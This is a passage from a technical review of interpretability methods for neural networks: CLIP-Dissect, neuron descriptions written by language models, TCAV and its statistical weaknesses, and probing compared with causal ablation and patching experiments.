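The choice of comparison matters a great deal. In its simple form, the measure behind their preferred one is

score(word, unit) = log p(word | B) − λ log p(word),

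where B is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high when CLIP considers the word a good fit for all of these images. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalizes words that fit the top images of other units as well. A refined version, which gives the top 100 images gradually decreasing weights, chose the right name for 95 percent of the final-layer units in a ResNet-50, when the list consisted of the 1,000 class names. Ordinary cosine similarity managed only 16 percent.

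CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. It can also name things that none of the images show. With an image collection that contained no dogs, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 units that detect dog breeds. But because it ignores where in the image a unit responds, it confuses concepts with the things that usually accompany them. For example, it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes.

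The more serious problem is that step 3 always produces a word, since some word always matches best. The ResNet-152 unit that people couldn't describe got the label "music". In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically by applying CLIP-Dissect to a network trained on video from a young child's head camera. They counted how many of 200 object names appeared among the unit labels. Slightly less than half appeared for the trained network, and about 28 percent appeared for a copy with random convolutional weights. Some of the copy's labels may reflect real differences between images, which even random layers preserve to a degree, but none can reflect anything the network learned. Ke and colleagues therefore tested whether the labelled units could be used to identify the objects they were named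 after. For the unit labelled "rug", for example, they checked whether its activation was highest for the rug among four pictures.

Researchers usually have another language model describe a language model's neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace this approach to Bills and colleagues, who applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. They collected passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked GPT-4 to summarize what the passages had in common. A language model then used only this summary to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment of a text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Every neuron got a description, but only about 1,000, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the description is poor, that the neuron has no simple meaning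 or that the predicting model made mistakes. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score is also hard to interpret because it depends on a second model that nobody fully understands.

### Testing the labels

The most common test is still to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. For CLIP-Dissect, two evaluators scored 500 random units this way, averaging 0.655, where 1 means the label fits and 0 means it doesn't. In a larger survey, the labels averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, but randomly chosen words got 2.61. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30 percent of units have no simple explanation. This figure depends on a cut-off they set so that the remaining labels would average 0.75 with the evaluators. Labels below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so many of the "uninterpretable" units had a label that fitted at least partly.

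Labels can also seem more accurate than they are when judged only by the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels tended to fit the top 0.1 percent of images well, but images from the top 1 or 5 percent often showed quite different things.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the scoring methods with two checks. The first removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, and a score passes if it does so for more than 90 percent of units. Five of 18 scores passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. A separate test used units with known meanings to measure how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result.

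| Score | Units whose score fell with labels removed | Units whose score fell with labels added | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Share of activating inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

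People who judge a unit's top images estimate the share of activating inputs that show the concept. This score never fell when the concept became too broad. The human ratings of both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect have this weakness, so the 71 percent for conv5 may include labels that are far too general.

The score that Bills and colleagues used has a similar flaw, because they calculated the correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs. If a concept occurs in 1 percent of inputs and its labels are doubled at random, a sample of 25 random inputs gains only 0.25 labels on average, so the score usually stays the same. Some of the roughly 1,000 GPT-2 XL neurons with high scores may therefore also have descriptions that are too broad.

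## TCAV: measuring sensitivity to a concept the analyst defines by examples

TCAV starts from a concept, which an analyst defines with example pictures, and looks for a matching direction in one of the network's layers, whereas Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect start from a unit and look for a word that fits it. TCAV then measures whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the network's score for a class, so the result concerns the network's output as well as the contents of a layer.

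### From example pictures to a score

To test whether a classifier's "zebra" score is sensitive to stripes, Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
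3. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved a small step along the CAV.
4. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the change is positive. This share is the *TCAV score*.
5. Repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Step 3 relies on the gradient, ∇h(x), which lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation in the layer increases. The sensitivity of picture *x* to the concept is the gradient multiplied by the CAV, **v**:

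S(x) = ∇h(x) · **v**

Suppose a layer has only two units, the gradient for one zebra picture is (0.6, −0.2) and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, so this picture counts as one positive, just as it would if its sensitivity were 0.001.

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score shows how consistently a step along the CAV raises the zebra score, but not by how much. A concept with a score of 0.9 could therefore have a much smaller effect than one with a score of 0.7. Scores near 0.5 suggest no consistent effect, and scores near 0 usually mean that a step toward the concept lowers the class score. A class that doesn't respond to the concept would also score 0, because a sensitivity of exactly zero isn't positive. Kim and colleagues mention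 that the size of the sensitivities could be used instead, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

Step 5 is necessary because any two groups of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. A meaningful concept should give similar scores whichever random pictures it is compared with. In GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer, but the test correctly removed it.

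However, this test is too easy to pass. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1 / √500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. That is highly significant, but a meaningless direction could produce the same result. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that TCAV's test had a false positive rate of 100 percent on the concepts it considered. One likely reason is that all 500 runs use the same concept pictures. Even pictures with nothing in common would shift every CAV in a similar direction and could produce consistent scores.

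A *permutation test* avoids this problem. It shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" among the pictures, trains CAVs on the shuffled groups, and checks whether the real concept stands out from the results. Its false positive rate on the same concepts was 0 percent. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) also uses CAVs trained on random pictures as its baseline, instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5.

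### The original tests

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used object classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The colour red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to represent a dumbbell also showed an arm holding it. They also found signs of bias, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron".

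Many of these results come from *relative* CAVs, which use other concepts in place of random pictures. For "striped", the contrasting group might consist of dotted and meshed textures. The score then shows whether the zebra class responds to stripes as opposed to other textures, a narrower question than whether it responds to stripes at all.

Most of these findings confirmed what people already believed about the networks, so they provide little evidence about whether TCAV is reliable when the answer is unknown. The caption experiment is a better test. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. For one network, the word always matched the picture. For the others, a random word replaced the matching one with some probability, up to 100 percent. A network could learn to use the object, the word or both. The researchers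 then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would fall if it had relied on the words.

All four networks recognized cabs mainly from the image. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the image. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different sources of information, although concepts such as "striped" and "dotted" are much harder to separate than a picture and its caption.

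Kim and colleagues also used these networks to test *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They showed maps to 50 people and asked how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants chose the right answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong. They didn't see TCAV scores, so the study didn't test how well people would interpret those.

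The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose it and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the scores sometimes departed from the doctors' rules. For example, a type of aneurysm that indicates more severe disease had a relatively high score. This was consistent with the network often grading level 1 cases as level 2, and a doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The network's sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause of the mistakes, but confirming it would require changing the network and checking whether the mistakes became rarer.

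### How the chosen pictures shape a CAV

In an early test of how much the random pictures matter, *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) used CAVs for "fins" to sort pictures of tiger sharks and great white sharks. Recall ranged from 19 to 78 percent depending on the random seed.

A CAV also depends on where the concept pictures come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once with Broden's ADE20k pictures and once with its Pascal pictures. Each CAV identified its concept reasonably well within its own collection, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

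Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the collections' different content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures but 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Some of the difference between the CAVs may also be noise, because many directions can separate a limited number of pictures in a space with many dimensions. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same collection would show how much is noise. Network Dissection has the same weakness. Of 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both collections, 60 got very different names, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

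High accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this by training probes without any examples of the concept. To make a false "horse" probe, they trained an ordinary one, collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses, and used those as the positive examples for a second probe. Across 148 concepts from Broden, such probes identified the real concept with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The ordinary and false CAVs also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that accompany the concept. Their CAV for "car", for example, also responded to roads and vegetation.

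These CAVs were still partly right. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used pictures of dogs to measure how often a step along the "dog" CAV raised the output for each of the network's 1,000 classes. It did so about 70 percent of the time for dog breeds and close to 50 percent for most other classes.

Using a classifier to find the direction causes another problem. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out that a classifier is trained to separate two groups, which can require weights on activity unrelated to the concept. Suppose unit 1 responds to both stripes and brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness. The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the brightness, so the CAV is about (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to a picture changes only unit 1, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). If the gradient is (0.2, 0.5), the sensitivity is 0.2 along the concept's own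 direction but −0.21 along the CAV, so the CAV gives the wrong sign, and the sign is all that TCAV counts.

The proposed remedy is a *pattern-based* CAV, which in the simplest case is the average activation for the concept pictures minus the average for the others. In the example above, brightness cancels out as long as both groups are equally bright on average. If the striped pictures were brighter on average, the CAV would still include brightness.

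### Concepts that occur together

When two concepts usually occur together, a CAV for one can include the other. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object. They trained two networks to detect striped triangles, one on images where all combinations were equally common and the other on images where triangles were the only red objects. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score, although colour was irrelevant to the task.

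They think the second network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This argument isn't conclusive, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the second network's training images, so the network could have given it some weight without making mistakes. The TCAV score alone can't show whether the network responds to red itself or only to triangles. Deciding whether a network uses a concept takes other kinds of experiment. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists this problem among the main weaknesses of CAVs, along with their instability.

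Nicolson and colleagues found a more worrying case in a network they trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They tested it for concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the contrasting pictures were random, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when experts had labelled those pictures as lacking the relevant structure. But with the expert-labelled pictures, the CAV for regular vascular structures was now more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other. The two concepts shared contrasting pictures, so both CAVs may have partly represented the difference between those pictures and everything else.

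Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and those for the irregular structures were high for malignant cases, as a dermatologist would expect. To catch misleading scores like these, Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense. They also recommend checking which parts of the picture each CAV depends on, because a concept that always appears on the left of the example pictures can produce a CAV that works only there.

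TCAV scores can also be manipulated deliberately, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) demonstrates.

### Different layers, different answers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the choice of layer can change the conclusion. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could separate "striped" pictures from others with more than 96 percent accuracy in every layer they tested. But stripes appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards only in a late layer, while in earlier layers these classes appeared insensitive to stripes. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" seemed to raise a class's score in one layer and lower it in the next.

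Such contradictions are in the minority but not negligible. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, where half the layers point each way, to 1, where all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 23 percent of the scores for Elements and 14 percent for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

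They also proved that CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats at regular intervals along the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so scores from different layers are best understood as tests of related but different versions of a concept. They recommend testing several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports better agreement among layers in a network's final block when it computes CAVs with a different method, SignalCAV, but this agreement doesn't prove that the CAVs represent the intended concept.

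### Which concepts, and how many

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognizes beds and uses them to recognize bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to recognize than bedrooms. They compared how well models recognize concepts and classes using normalized average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that show something above those that don't, adjusted for how common it is. The median was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes those concepts are supposed to explain. For CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes, the median was 2.3 percent for the attributes and 65.9 percent for the species.

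They also looked at how IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into a weighted sum of concepts, explains individual classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, but its five most important concepts all scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9 percent to "screen door" at 9.6 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the scenes. Their scores came from a network trained to recognize scenes, while the concept scores came from linear models that used features from a network trained on objects. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference. But many of Broden's concepts have few labelled pictures, and some may be hard to learn for that reason alone. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust an explanation, but it does not prove that the network ignores the concept.

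Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 participants explanations that listed weighted concepts for each class. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a picture, and the interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures per class instead.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts in the picture that participants recognized | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
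|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more concepts, and their predictions did not improve. Even the shortest list was barely better than example pictures. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32 concepts. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. But the result suggests that any concept dictionary long enough to describe a network well may be too long for people to use.

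### Why more pictures may not settle the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that using more random pictures stabilizes the CAV but not necessarily the TCAV score. An analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next may therefore not be able to fix the problem this way. They kept the concept pictures fixed and proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The same pattern appeared in experiments with images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often levelled off as N increased.

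They attribute this mainly to pictures with a sensitivity close to zero. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra pictures have a clearly positive sensitivity, and the other 40 have a true sensitivity of zero. Small errors in the CAV push the estimates for those 40 above or below zero. All 100 pictures share the same CAV, so the 40 estimates may well change sign together, and the score could jump between 0.6 and 1.0. Using more random pictures makes the errors smaller, but even a tiny error can change the sign of an estimate when the true sensitivity is zero.

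Averaging several runs helps because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs. If the analyst instead needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a model's behaviour, a single run with as many pictures as possible is better. The advice also matters for methods such as ACE, which finds concepts without a list but uses TCAV scores to judge their importance.

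Another approach, Robust TCAV, ignores sensitivities below a threshold of 0.05 and computes the CAV as a difference between averages. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) used this variant, with 500 runs, to study models that predict where insects such as stoneflies live. The threshold protects against noise around zero, but a sensitivity just above 0.05 still counts fully, while one just below doesn't count at all.

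### Replacing the sign count with a smooth score

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. For a class with *m* pictures, their score is

(1/m) Σ Φ(κ S(xᵢ) / τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity for picture *i* across repeated draws of the analyst's example pictures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ controls how steep the curve is, and a very large κ gives the original TCAV score.

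With κ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the picture with a sensitivity of 0.36 is three standard deviations above zero and contributes 0.999. The picture with a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes 0.503, and a change of sign would barely alter that. If errors are normally distributed and there is no prior expectation about the effect, each contribution at κ = 1 is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

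Schnoor and colleagues also challenge the practice of splitting pictures among many runs. Suppose a picture's sensitivity averages two standard deviations above zero when all the pictures go into one CAV. It would then be positive in about 98 percent of cases. Splitting the pictures into 25 groups makes the standard deviation of each estimate five times as large, so the average sensitivity is only 0.4 standard deviations above zero. The sensitivity is then positive in about 66 percent of cases, and the average score over the 25 runs tends towards 0.66. This average is more stable, but it understates how clear the evidence is. A smooth score with κ = 1/√(s − 1), where *s* is the number of runs, has the same expected value as the average. It needs only one CAV, and under their model its variance is never larger and typically about a third smaller.

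They tested the method on CUB with ten attributes and ten species, drawing new example pictures 250 times for each setting. The smooth score with the matching κ had the lowest variance of the methods they compared. But the concepts' ranking hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would gain little from the new score.

The smooth score with κ = 1 also measures how confident we are in the sign of the effect, not how large the effect is. If more pictures reduced the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.0003, the sensitivity of 0.001 would be more than three standard deviations above zero and would again count almost as much as 0.36.

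Smoothing also does not correct a CAV that represents the wrong thing. An attribute such as a yellow breast is common in some species and rare in others, so the difference between all birds with and without it partly reflects a difference between species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The two directions sometimes gave considerably different scores. Adding example pictures made the CAV more precise, but it still partly reflected species, and the error of some smooth scores relative to the species-balanced reference rose slightly.

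## A concept that can be read from a network but is not used by it

Belinkov's main objection to probes was that a concept can be decoded from a layer without affecting the network's answer. For example, suppose a network scores photographs for the class "mountain", and its first layer has two units. Their activations depend on the slope of the ground (a = 1 if gentle, 3 if steep) and on snow (c = 1 if present, 0 if absent). Unit 1 outputs a + c and unit 2 outputs a − c. The second layer adds the two outputs to get the mountain score.

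| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Mountain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, no snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gentle, snow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Steep, no snow | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Steep, snow | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A linear probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 identifies snow perfectly. But snow raises one unit by as much as it lowers the other, and the second layer weights both units equally, so snow does not change the mountain score. The network therefore uses both units but not the direction (1, −1), which carries the snow information.

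A concept can also seem readable from a network because it correlates with another concept. Suppose another network represents snow and uses that information, but has no separate information about skis. If 95 percent of the photographs with skis show snow and only 5 percent of those without skis do, a probe for "skis" can be 95 percent accurate just by detecting snow. The network uses the probe's direction, which represents snow but is labeled "skis". Changing the activations along that direction would change the network's answer, so an intervention that can detect an unused direction can miss a mislabeled one.

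### Early tests in language networks

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where knowing a verb's tense could not help. Like the language model that Mu and Andreas studied, the networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, but they saw only pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense. The researchers also trained the same kinds of networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in both sets of networks. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent when it had been trained on ordinary pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

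Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been learned from large amounts of text. When the networks started with random vectors, both figures fell to about 63 percent, still above chance. In an artificial task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

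High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a property. The experiment doesn't show that the networks trained on ordinary pairs ignored tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not change the representations of tense to see whether the answers changed.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did make such changes. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and tried to make its last layer "forget" a property:

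1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation vector. For a direction **w** of length 1, this replaces **h** with **h** − (**w** · **h**)**w**.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Measure how accurately the model now predicts words.

For a property with several labels, each round removes one direction per label. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Word accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal, because BERT's input in this experiment included the word it had to predict.

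| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
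| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase starts were easy to decode from BERT, but removing them did not hurt its performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. They may also matter slightly when BERT has to guess a hidden word, as it does in training. In that setting, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

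The fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 percent for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer destroys nearly everything, whichever ones are removed. When the words were hidden, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7 percent, which by the researchers' own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the property. The researchers also gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output step. This restored accuracy to 92.7 percent for the 45 parts of speech but only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

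### Removing units from image networks

In image networks, researchers have mostly removed whole units by setting their activations to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond to a single class matter most. They measured *class selectivity* as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its average for all others. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to only one class.

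A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, though they acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler features.

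Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect on individual classes. They took an AlexNet trained on scenes and removed a unit that responds to beds. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

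The two groups agree that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, and that removing a selective unit does less overall damage than removing others. They disagree about whether a unit's selectivity predicts the damage to particular classes when it is removed. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) considers the largest loss in any class and reports only a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, because many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure. A unit's match with a Broden concept predicted the damage less well than its class selectivity did, so a Network Dissection label is a poor guide to how much any one class depends on the unit.

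Removing groups of units has clearer effects. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues identified the four units that most reduced accuracy for ski resorts when removed one at a time. These units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5 percent, while removing the other 492 instead left it at 77.7 percent. The researchers chose the units using training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result isn't just due to choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

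Removing one unit can also do little harm because others carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such redundancy, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites experiments in which selectivity appeared useful only when researchers removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the rest of the network learned its weights with the unit present, so removing it afterwards can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Researchers can instead discourage selectivity during training and see whether the network performs worse.

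The strongest evidence that units are labelled correctly comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" units, more than half of the tree area disappeared from the pictures, and parts of buildings appeared where the trees had been. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, which could have many causes, because what disappeared matched the units' label.

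### Counting, truth and hierarchies

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector, called a *token*, for each patch in every layer. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the last step calculates the answer from CLS.

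To test whether a token affects the count, the study used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one picture's run into another's. For example, one picture contained objects A and B, and the other only A. Copying A's token from the first picture into the second in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both pictures contained A. Yet linear probes recovered the total count poorly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token were already about 90 percent accurate in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final ones.

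The likely explanation is that the network moves information about the objects into CLS and then no longer uses the copies left in the object tokens, though they can still be decoded. The weak probe results in the middle layers are harder to interpret. The probes were trained to predict the exact total, but a token might hold partial information, such as the presence of another object nearby, that a probe trained on different labels would have found. The probes also had only 750 training pictures, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector, although this was enough for CLS.

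A truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B gives a more mixed result. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 learned features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" depended on each feature, as measured by the gradient. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

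Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27 percent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6 percent, and removing random features reversed 1 percent. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in the stricter tests. The rates were 10.5 and 5.9 percent over five repetitions, and 12.2 and 8.5 percent when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe-only features therefore had less influence than the shared ones, but still had some. Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use some of what the probe detects.

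In one test with 800 statements, removing the shared features reversed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", which is different from representing whether a statement is true.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared decoding with steering in four models. For example, they tried to decode from a model's activations for "Paris" that it is part of France. To steer the model, they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now gave Germany a higher probability. For animals and other organisms, decoding in Qwen3 14B was 80 percent accurate, but steering worked only 12 percent of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 percent.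 Directions fitted in one domain often decoded relations in another, but steering with them was much less successful.

Steering can fail even when a model uses the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier steered the model successfully in 35 percent of cases, while those from the researchers' method worked in 56 percent. Someone who had tried only the classifier would have underestimated how much the model uses these relations. The test also counts steering as a failure if it makes Germany more likely than before but still less likely than France.

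### How far TCAV's gradient helps

TCAV correctly gives the unused snow direction in the mountain example a sensitivity of 0. The gradient of the mountain score is (1, 1) and the snow direction is (1, −1), so their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. A probe alone would have shown only that snow can be decoded perfectly.

But the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a class score is 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s measures snow. The score rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a picture with s = 3, the gradient is zero, so TCAV measures no sensitivity, even though removing all the snow would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The gradient can also be steep for a feature that is barely active, in which case removing the feature changes little. In the Gemma experiment, the features with the steepest gradients reversed only 5.4 percent of answers, about as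 few as the features closest to the probe did. Tiwari and colleagues did not test TCAV, but TCAV relies on the same kind of local measurement.

Nor does the gradient help with a misnamed direction, as the high TCAV score for "red" in a network that detected striped triangles suggested.

### ICON decomposition

*ICON decomposition* addresses correlated concepts by analysing all the listed concepts together. It measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, after allowing for the other concepts and for the outcome that the network should predict:

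1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most closely. Subtract them and find the next pair, until new pairs add very little.
2. For each pair, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
3. Add up each concept's credit across all pairs. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

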